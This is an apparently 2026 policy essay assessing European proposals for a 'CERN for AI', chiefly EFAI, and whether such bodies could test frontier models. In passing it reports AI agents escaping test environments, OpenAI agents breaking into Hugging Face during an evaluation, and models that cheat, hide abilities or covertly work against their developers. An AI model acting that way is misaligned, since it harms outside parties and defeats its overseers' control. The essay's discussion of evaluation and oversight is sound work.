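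The second entity is the laboratory, a non-profit European company with the EDIC as its shareholder. It will hire the researchers, select the projects and divide the computing time among them. This separation is sensible because governments keep ownership of the expensive public computing resources, while a company that can recruit and pay staff outside civil service rules decides how to use them. It would also allow a government to contribute a few million GPU-hours without approving a research programme.

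An advisory committee will help choose the laboratory's leaders, early research topics and rules for allocating public computing time. Its members include Schölkopf, Menna El-Assady of ETH Zurich, Marylou Gabrié of the École normale supérieure in Paris, and Piotr Sankowski, who runs the Polish research institute IDEAS. They sit as individuals and do not represent their countries. El-Assady's seat gives a Swiss university a voice in the project, although Switzerland is not a founder.

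The laboratory will work on models of the physical world, new learning methods, simulation, and tools that speed up science. Libnanews gives the example of researchers using a world model to compare hypotheses in simulation before they book time in a real facility. These topics fit the view of LeCun, a Bologna signatory, who has argued for years that AI needs such models and that language models alone won't reach human-level intelligence. They also avoid a race in language models that EFAI could not afford. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* nonetheless describes the laboratory as working on frontier models to reduce Europe's reliance on American and Chinese suppliers. Whether its world models count as frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, will depend on what the laboratory's leaders decide to build.

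Little time remains before the planned start in the second quarter of 2027, when the founders also expect to announce more contributors. By then somebody has to appoint the leaders, create both legal entities and reserve the computing time.

### Safety in the plans for EFAI

The founders justify EFAI on the grounds of Europe's industrial competitiveness, scientific leadership, democratic resilience and technological sovereignty. Neither Libnanews, which covers the release in the most detail, nor Super Express mentions AI safety research among the laboratory's themes or a role in testing other developers' models. Poland's deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, told Super Express that the next breakthroughs in AI must be both made and applied in Europe.

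The occasion partly explains the omission. EFAI shared the day with eight large companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral. The French presidency expected their joint projects to add as much as €150 billion a year to European output by 2030 to 2035. An AFP report published by Boursorama, *Huit géants industriels européens s'engagent sur des projets* (2026), mentions EFAI in one sentence near the end, without naming it, and describes it as a way to encourage start-ups. Macron told the summit that Europeans had no choice but to accelerate.

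A year earlier, the Berlin announcement had promised more reliable models, which gave CFG an opening to ask for research on interpretability and robustness. The list of themes in Libnanews includes neither. It also omits agents, which were on the internal list in February. The British institute's most worrying results in 2026 came from tests of agents. New learning methods could still include safer ones, and the leaders can choose other themes once they are in post.

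Some of the same countries are funding safety-related research elsewhere. In 2026 the German research centre DFKI and its French counterpart, Inria, set up a joint centre for AI. According to DFKI's *Milestone for Europe's digital sovereignty*, the German research minister, Dorothee Bär, said the centre would do research on "secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence". Inria also has an agreement with the British institute, so it is a more likely place for testing expertise than EFAI as its founders have described it. However, "secure and trustworthy" usually refers to systems that researchers build themselves, and Bär's statement does not mention examining other developers' systems.

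EFAI will have to face the safety question of how openly to release its models, whether or not it plans to. The founders promise open science and also want start-ups to grow out of the results, but Libnanews points out that they have not decided on licences for the laboratory's findings, models or parameters. The laboratory can't take back a model's parameters once it publishes them, so if it built anything powerful, it would need staff who can measure dangerous capabilities, as CFG's staged releases did. The committee helping to choose EFAI's first leaders could make a strong practical case for an evaluation team without changing the laboratory's purpose.

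### EFAI against the six attributes

EFAI has more of the six attributes that Hoos and Irgens listed than the gigafactories or RAISE, though it has none in full:

| Attribute of CERN | EFAI as announced |
|---|---|
| International treaty | None. The seven states will use an EDIC, which needs the Commission's approval |
| Control by no single company, nation or body, and only public money | The states' consortium is the shareholder, but companies have pledged most of the €1 billion |
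| A scientific and a political delegate from each state | Scientists and entrepreneurs advise as individuals |
| Substantial, stable, long-term funding | Private pledges for five years, and computing time that governments have yet to confirm |
| Talent, money and equipment in one place | One laboratory with its own researchers, but computing time on existing public machines |
| Benefits for every member | Open science and new start-ups, with licences undecided |

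EFAI's greatest advantage over the Commission's programmes is that it will employ its own scientists. Hoos and Irgens largely got the coalition of countries they asked for, although the Commission still has to approve the consortium and is helping to supply the computing.

The laboratory differs most clearly from CERN in its private funding. AMD will help to fund the laboratory, which may come to depend on AMD's chips and engineers. AMD gets a prominent European user for its processors, and the laboratory gets hardware it could not otherwise afford. This arrangement is reasonable for research on world models. It would be more awkward if the laboratory ever evaluated frontier models, because AMD also supplies processors to OpenAI, and a company whose model received a bad report would quickly question the report because of AMD's funding.

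EFAI's funding is also less stable than CERN's. Its pledges end after five years, about when a laboratory opening in 2027 might expect results from its long-term research. The governments could then renew their support through the EDIC, but nothing announced in Paris obliges them to.

Membership could matter more for safety than any of this. CFG had again suggested Canadian, Swiss and British partners, but all seven founders are EU states. This leaves out the United Kingdom and its testing institute.

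## December 2026: could any of these bodies test frontier models?

Only one European plan for a CERN for AI has included a unit for examining other developers' models. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) proposed that unit in 2024 but left it out of its 2025 blueprint. Founders can still give a laboratory a new task more easily than a new budget, staff or legal form. A fair way to judge each design is therefore by how much of what a testing body needs it already includes, even if nobody planned it as one.

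The British institute's record suggests that testers need five things. They need access to a model before its release, when the developer can still correct it. They need skilled staff to draw out what the model can do, computing power to run the tests, and secure premises, because a leaked model or a working cyberattack could cause the harm they are trying to prevent. They also need independence from the companies they test, since other governments will discount a report by a competitor or a paid supplier.

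### Four designs and five needs

The candidates are CFG's institute, the AI gigafactories, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) and the treaty body that Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens of CAIRNE want. So far, the plan for the treaty body is only a list of CERN's attributes.

None of these bodies has a right to see unreleased models. CFG's institute would have to ask its competitors for access. A gigafactory will host many models, but they will belong to its customers, who would leave if the operator examined them without permission. EFAI's two named partners supply chips and cloud services, so they have no frontier models to offer. A treaty could require its members to make developers on their territory share models, but the leading developers are in the United States and China, which would probably not sign.

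Article 92 of the EU's AI Act offers a way round this, as it allows the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf. Experts from any of the four bodies could do that work, but they would have to accept a close relationship with the Commission. CFG wanted to keep its evaluation unit away from regulators so that companies would confide in it, and Hoos and Irgens name the Commission among the bodies that should not control a CERN for AI.

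Staff are easier to get. CFG budgeted an average of €500,000 a year per person. At that rate, 30 evaluators, about as many as the British institute's technical researchers in May 2024, would cost €15 million a year. That is 1 per cent of CFG's staff budget and about 7.5 per cent of EFAI's annual resources, if all of its first billion were cash. EFAI could therefore afford a small team without new pledges, although its founders have yet to appoint any leaders. The gigafactories will employ engineers and sales staff, whose skills are not in evaluation.

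A treaty body on CAIRNE's model would rely heavily on visiting scientists. That suits research, but a testing team has to be ready when a model arrives, needs security vetting, and builds skill by testing one model after another. The body would need a permanent core of evaluators, and it would have to compete for them with the companies whose models it tests.

CFG has the most developed security plan, though its initial protection was probably too weak. The gigafactories should be well guarded but need not handle classified information. EFAI has announced nothing about security and expects to use public computers in several places, each of which it would have to secure. Hoos and Irgens do not list security among CERN's attributes. A treaty body might appeal to a developer worried about its trade secrets, because national police and courts usually may not enter an international organisation's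 premises or inspect its archives without its consent.

CAIRNE's design offers the most independence. A publicly funded body that answered to many states would have little to gain from a developer's success or failure. It would lose this advantage if it also trained frontier models, as CLAIRE wanted its 2023 moonshot to do. CFG's institute would sell models in the same market as the companies it assessed. The gigafactories may rent space to American cloud companies, and AMD, one of EFAI's funders, supplies processors to OpenAI.

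| Need | CFG's institute | Gigafactories | EFAI | Treaty body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to unreleased models | Only if its competitors agree | None | None planned | Only by agreement, or as the Commission's appointed expert |
| Skilled staff | Large budget, but the 2025 version has no evaluation unit | Engineers, no evaluators | Own researchers, no evaluators announced | Visiting scientists, so it would need a permanent core |
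| Computing | More than enough | More than enough, shared with paying customers | More than enough, if the states confirm it | Enough, if members pay |
| Secure premises | Detailed plan, too weak at first | Good physical security, no duty to handle classified work | Undecided | Undecided, with possible legal immunity |
| Independence | Poor, because it sells rival models | Poor, because developers may be customers | Fair, with a chip supplier as funder | Good, if it trains no frontier models |

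Funding can fill most of the gaps in the table, but it can't secure access to frontier models, which depends on decisions by developers, the Commission and sometimes the American government.

### What 100 million GPU-hours would buy

The 100 million GPU-hours a year that EFAI's founding states are considering equal about 11,400 processors running non-stop. Suppose each does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, or about 40 per cent of the top speed of Nvidia's H100. With about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds in a year, the total is:

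11,400 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

EFAI's yearly compute allowance is under a third of the roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that outside estimates give for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025. EFAI would need its whole allowance for about three and a half years, with no experiments or failed runs, to match one model that is already old. Still, the yearly total is about 14 times the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, so the laboratory could train a model that needs careful testing long before it could train one that competes with those of the leading companies.

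Testing uses far less compute. The British institute's 23 successful attacks on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, cost roughly $7,000 in total. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that would buy 3,500 GPU-hours, which EFAI's allowance would supply in about 18 minutes.

The $7,000 covers only the successful final runs, not the specialists who built the network, the older model's failed attempts or the work of finding good instructions and tools. Costs will also rise as testers give models longer tasks. But even if the computing for a full round of tests cost $700,000, a hundred times as much, it would use 350,000 GPU-hours, or 0.35 per cent of EFAI's yearly allowance.

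A tester needs more hardware of its own for models with public weights. A model with 671 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 671 gigabytes and fits comfortably on 16 H100s with 80 gigabytes apiece. Running a hundred copies for a week, to make many attempts at once, would take about 269,000 GPU-hours (16 × 100 × 168). That is a lot of computing time for a university, but only about a quarter of 1 per cent of what EFAI may get.

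A tester usually can't run a closed model on its own processors, because the developer keeps the weights and runs the model itself. Testers are therefore limited much more by access than by computing power. If Europe only wanted to test frontier models, it could do so with a small fraction of the computing power it is planning, and most of the money for a CERN for AI would need another justification.

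### Do testers have to build models?

Many supporters of a European frontier laboratory would reply that testing and building can't be cleanly separated. The CFG report warned against Europe governing a technology it has no part in creating. Engineers who have trained a large model know which kinds of data give it which skills, how a badly chosen reward leads it to cheat, and what extra training would bring out an ability it seems to lack. They can also guess what the next generation of models will do. Testers without that background may rely on outdated tests.

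The best evidence against this argument is the developers' choice of evaluators. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. None of these outside evaluators trains frontier models. Apollo will examine selected models, some unreleased, for signs that they covertly work against their developers' intentions. METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will analyse models during training.

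The evaluators get saved versions of models, source code, training data and conversations with the engineers responsible. OpenAI evidently thinks outsiders can study even the training process if it gives them enough information. The British institute also learned to test frontier models without building one, though it hired people who had worked at companies that build them. The main thing testers lack is information, which developers can provide or withhold.

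That leaves a narrower but much stronger argument for building. A tester needs to know whether its tests work, and the cleanest way to find out is to try them on a model whose faults it already knows. For instance, researchers can train a model to hide an ability, then check whether colleagues who haven't been told about it can find it. This doesn't require any developer's permission, and for most experiments a smaller model, or a public model with some additional training, can replace a frontier model.

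One per cent of EFAI's allowance, or a million GPU-hours, would provide about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the same assumed speed. That is more than four times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, and enough to train many small models with planted faults. EFAI may be better suited to training such models than to any other part of frontier testing, because its mandate already includes new learning methods and its staff will know how to train models. The results would be useful to any tester, including the British institute.

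Testers need to understand developers' judgements as well as their engineering. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that developers make judgements about what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without telling companies how to make them. Europe could ask for this disclosure without a laboratory. It would help a tester to know, for example, that a company had stopped after 10 attempts at a task when the model was still getting better.

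The case for building and testing models in one institution was stronger before 2023, because nobody had yet shown that a government could recruit good evaluators any other way.

### CERN's open publication and secret work

A body that tests frontier models could not fully follow the publication rule in CERN's convention, because a full account of a cyberattack or a biological risk could help someone cause harm. Developers also won't share source code or unreleased models with a laboratory that must publish what it learns.

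The convention's ban on military work also complicates testing. A civilian laboratory can check whether a model helps people make biological weapons, because the purpose is to protect the public. But the people who know which details matter often work for defence ministries or intelligence agencies, which may be interested in the findings for offensive purposes. Working with them could deter some governments and scientists who would join a CERN for AI because it kept its distance from such agencies.

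The conflict affects only part of the work. Testers can publish their methods, their success rates and how uncertain these are without releasing the working attack. The British institute's findings on GPT-6 Astra's forbidden attacks did not give readers the means to carry out an attack. Tests for unintended behaviour, such as cheating or ignoring instructions, can be almost fully open, because they show how the model fails without showing readers how to do harm.

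The Euratom Treaty of 1957, which created a European community for civil nuclear energy, also offers a precedent for keeping some research secret. It has rules for grading information by how much secrecy its members' defence interests require. The drafters of an AI treaty could do the same and keep CERN's publication rule for research that doesn't need secrecy. CFG reached a similar answer without a treaty by dividing its institute into an open and a restricted tier.

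Secrecy makes a testing body harder to believe. If the EU announced that an American model could help someone build a pathogen but withheld the evidence, the US government could simply disagree. The usual remedy is to show the evidence to a few trusted governments or, better, to test the model jointly, as the British and American institutes have done. This would be easier for a body with seven members than for one with 27, all of which would want to read the restricted reports. EFAI has the right number of members, but its founders have promised open science, which may conflict with keeping reports restricted.

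### What EU bodies got to see in 2026

No EU body is known to have tested a frontier model in 2026 before its developer began supplying it to customers. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, came closest, but the two main models it received arrived late.

The Commission spent the spring asking for access to frontier models. In May OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, welcomed the offer but could not yet say whether ENISA, the AI Office or another department would receive the model. When a journalist asked how the Commission would protect it, he had no details to give. The Commission had also met Anthropic four or five times about Mythos Preview, with no sign that it would get access, although the British institute had already tested the model.

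On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it. *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that he credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic" and said the agency already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. ENISA got Astra about a week after its launch, according to *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5* (Gouin-Peyrot, 2026). Anthropic had agreed in June to share Mythos 5 but delivered it only in September.

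ENISA had pre-release access in the literal sense, because Mythos 5 was never open to the general public. But Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) notes that approved partners had already been using the model for three months. ENISA's findings therefore could not affect the decision to supply it to them. Anthropic had also launched the next version, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September. If ENISA took the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice considers appropriate, it would have finished its report in the second week of October, after Anthropic had replaced the model.

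ENISA's access was a negotiated favour. Regnier did not say whether ENISA had a version without safeguards, how long it could keep the model or whether it could publish its results. The British institute, by comparison, has tested models with their cyber filters off and published detailed scores. A version with safeguards may be enough for ENISA's main job, which is to help Europe defend its networks, but testing it would not establish what the model could do for an attacker who got past the safeguards.

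The Commission gained its legal powers while these talks were going on. Less than a month later, on 29 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One group of requests dealt with safety, security and the use of independent outside evaluators. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If a company's answers are insufficient, the Office can then evaluate the model.

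Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters in Lisbon that the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November about agents that had escaped from test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

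An information request is a sensible first step, and Virkkunen said an investigation could follow. But the questions show how little the AI Office could find out for itself. An institute with its own testers might have found some of this behaviour in a simulation, as the British did with Astra.

It is also unclear whether the AI Act covers models before they go on sale. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the law generally exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. Specialists therefore doubt that it applies to the July attack, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. A Commission official argued that the law can apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market.

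The dispute also matters for testing. If the specialists are right, the Commission's power to examine a model probably begins on the day the developer starts selling it in the EU. The Commission could still examine it earlier if the developer agreed, and a company expecting an inspection in its first week of sales has some reason to agree. That is more leverage than the British institute has, but the Commission couldn't require early access, and a company can respond by launching in Europe later.

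The AI Office is meanwhile hiring outside organisations for skills it lacks. In November the consultancy Capgemini announced that it would lead a consortium with another consultancy, Wavestone, and France's national testing laboratory, LNE, to help the Office assess cyber risks. According to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*, Capgemini will model new kinds of attack, develop evaluation tools and carry out technical assessments at the Office's request. The reasoning behind the plan is that private firms can build and update such tests faster than state bodies alone.

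This contract may be the quickest way to get a European testing capability, and it is the first one that EU institutions have commissioned. As with any outsourcing, though, much of what the consortium learns will stay with its members when the contract ends. Consultancies also help clients adopt AI products, so the Office will need to know about their dealings with the developers they assess. LNE has fewer such ties, and a permanent public team built around it would be closer to what the British have.

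Two further ideas would put European evaluators inside the developers' laboratories. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams there. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the AI Office has asked for expert advice on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk. A European team with the access that OpenAI has promised its four evaluators would see more than anyone with an ordinary account on a company's website. But as with every other kind of access, the developer decides who gets it. OpenAI chose the four, and none of them is an EU public body.

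### Developers and Washington as readers

A European body that solved these problems would still have to persuade others to use its findings. Developers might be the easiest to convince, because they can check a finding themselves. If European testers showed that a model's safeguards failed in one of the EU's smaller languages, the company could repeat the test in an afternoon and would have good reason to fix the fault, whoever found it. The testers could also specialise in the industrial equipment that European manufacturers make.

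The companies also increasingly need outside testers. Virkkunen describes outside testing of very capable models as an obligation under the AI Act. In the United States, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia promised to hire an outside auditor by the end of December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January, according to a White House statement after a meeting on 3 December. Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, quotes the statement in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

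These commitments could create demand for European evaluators or reduce it. A company that has hired an auditor to satisfy the White House and given four evaluators a place in its laboratory could reasonably question whether a fifth would add anything. It may offer the Commission the auditor's report instead of access to the model. The Commission would then be in roughly the same position as before, judging a report without being able to repeat the tests.

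American officials would be harder to convince. They have their own testing institute, and they may treat a critical European report on an American model as part of a trade dispute, particularly if the report came from an institution that sold a competing model. The June restrictions on foreign users also suggest that they want to ration access to the best systems. A European body would have to build trust slowly, perhaps by testing a model alongside the American institute and getting the same results.

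The American audience also includes state governments. California is suing OpenAI over what its attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls a loss of control, and counts the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents, according to ITPro. Virkkunen noted that several American states were investigating too. State officials with few testers of their own might well use European evidence about the same models, if the AI Office could share it.

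### The US-China dialogue

On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical descriptions from the two governments, though the White House called the arrangement the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both described a bilateral exchange of views on risks and benefits, with the next round due in or by November.

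In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the dialogue had begun. He said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also wanted human judgement to stay in control of the technology. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* adds that he warned both countries to have no illusions about their differences.

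Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to take the talks further at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. Expectations beforehand were modest. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, who considered an AI arms control treaty very unlikely in the foreseeable future. The investor Stephen Wu thought the hotline's value would depend on how the text defined an incident and who answered at each end, since a stolen model and a market crash would call for different people.

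Europe has no seat in the dialogue, and neither government's description provides for one. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* on 24 November that Brussels was hoping for a global AI deal after the American midterm elections.

Testing expertise could bring Europe closer to these talks because neither the United States nor China would be reassured by the other country's assessment of its own models. Neither is likely to hand an unreleased model to the other's testers. A competent third party could examine models from both, and many of the best Chinese models have public weights, so a European team could start on those without asking permission.

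Europe may also have information that the others want. The AI Act obliges developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office, whereas the American accord is voluntary. If an agent from a company in San Francisco broke into a hospital in Lyon through a server in Shanghai, officials in all three places would need to know quickly that nobody had ordered it. Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as quoted by the Straits Times, that without a hotline it was unclear how either power could assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack. An office that collected reliable reports and could reproduce the behaviour in a laboratory would have useful evidence to share.

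The argument against is that skill has not so far earned countries a place in the dialogue between the United States and China. Those two are talking to each other because they are home to the companies that build the models, and each can make promises about what its companies will do. The EU can make few such promises. Britain is the clearest example, since it isn't part of the dialogue either, despite its institute's experience. A new European body would start years behind the British and compete with them for the role of neutral expert.

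This is the stronger of the two arguments about a seat. A neutral tester is only possible if both Washington and Beijing want one, and neither has asked for it. The Commission's incident reports are also less useful than they could be while Virkkunen still learns about some incidents from newspapers.

But Europe's work could inform talks between the US and China on testing even if Europe takes no part in them. American officials will presumably bring methods that their own institute has developed, some of them with the British and with the international network of testing institutes, which includes the EU and France. If a European team found a better way to detect models that hide their abilities, for example, it could publish the method through that network. The American and Chinese governments could then try it on their own models instead of relying on Europe's claims about it.
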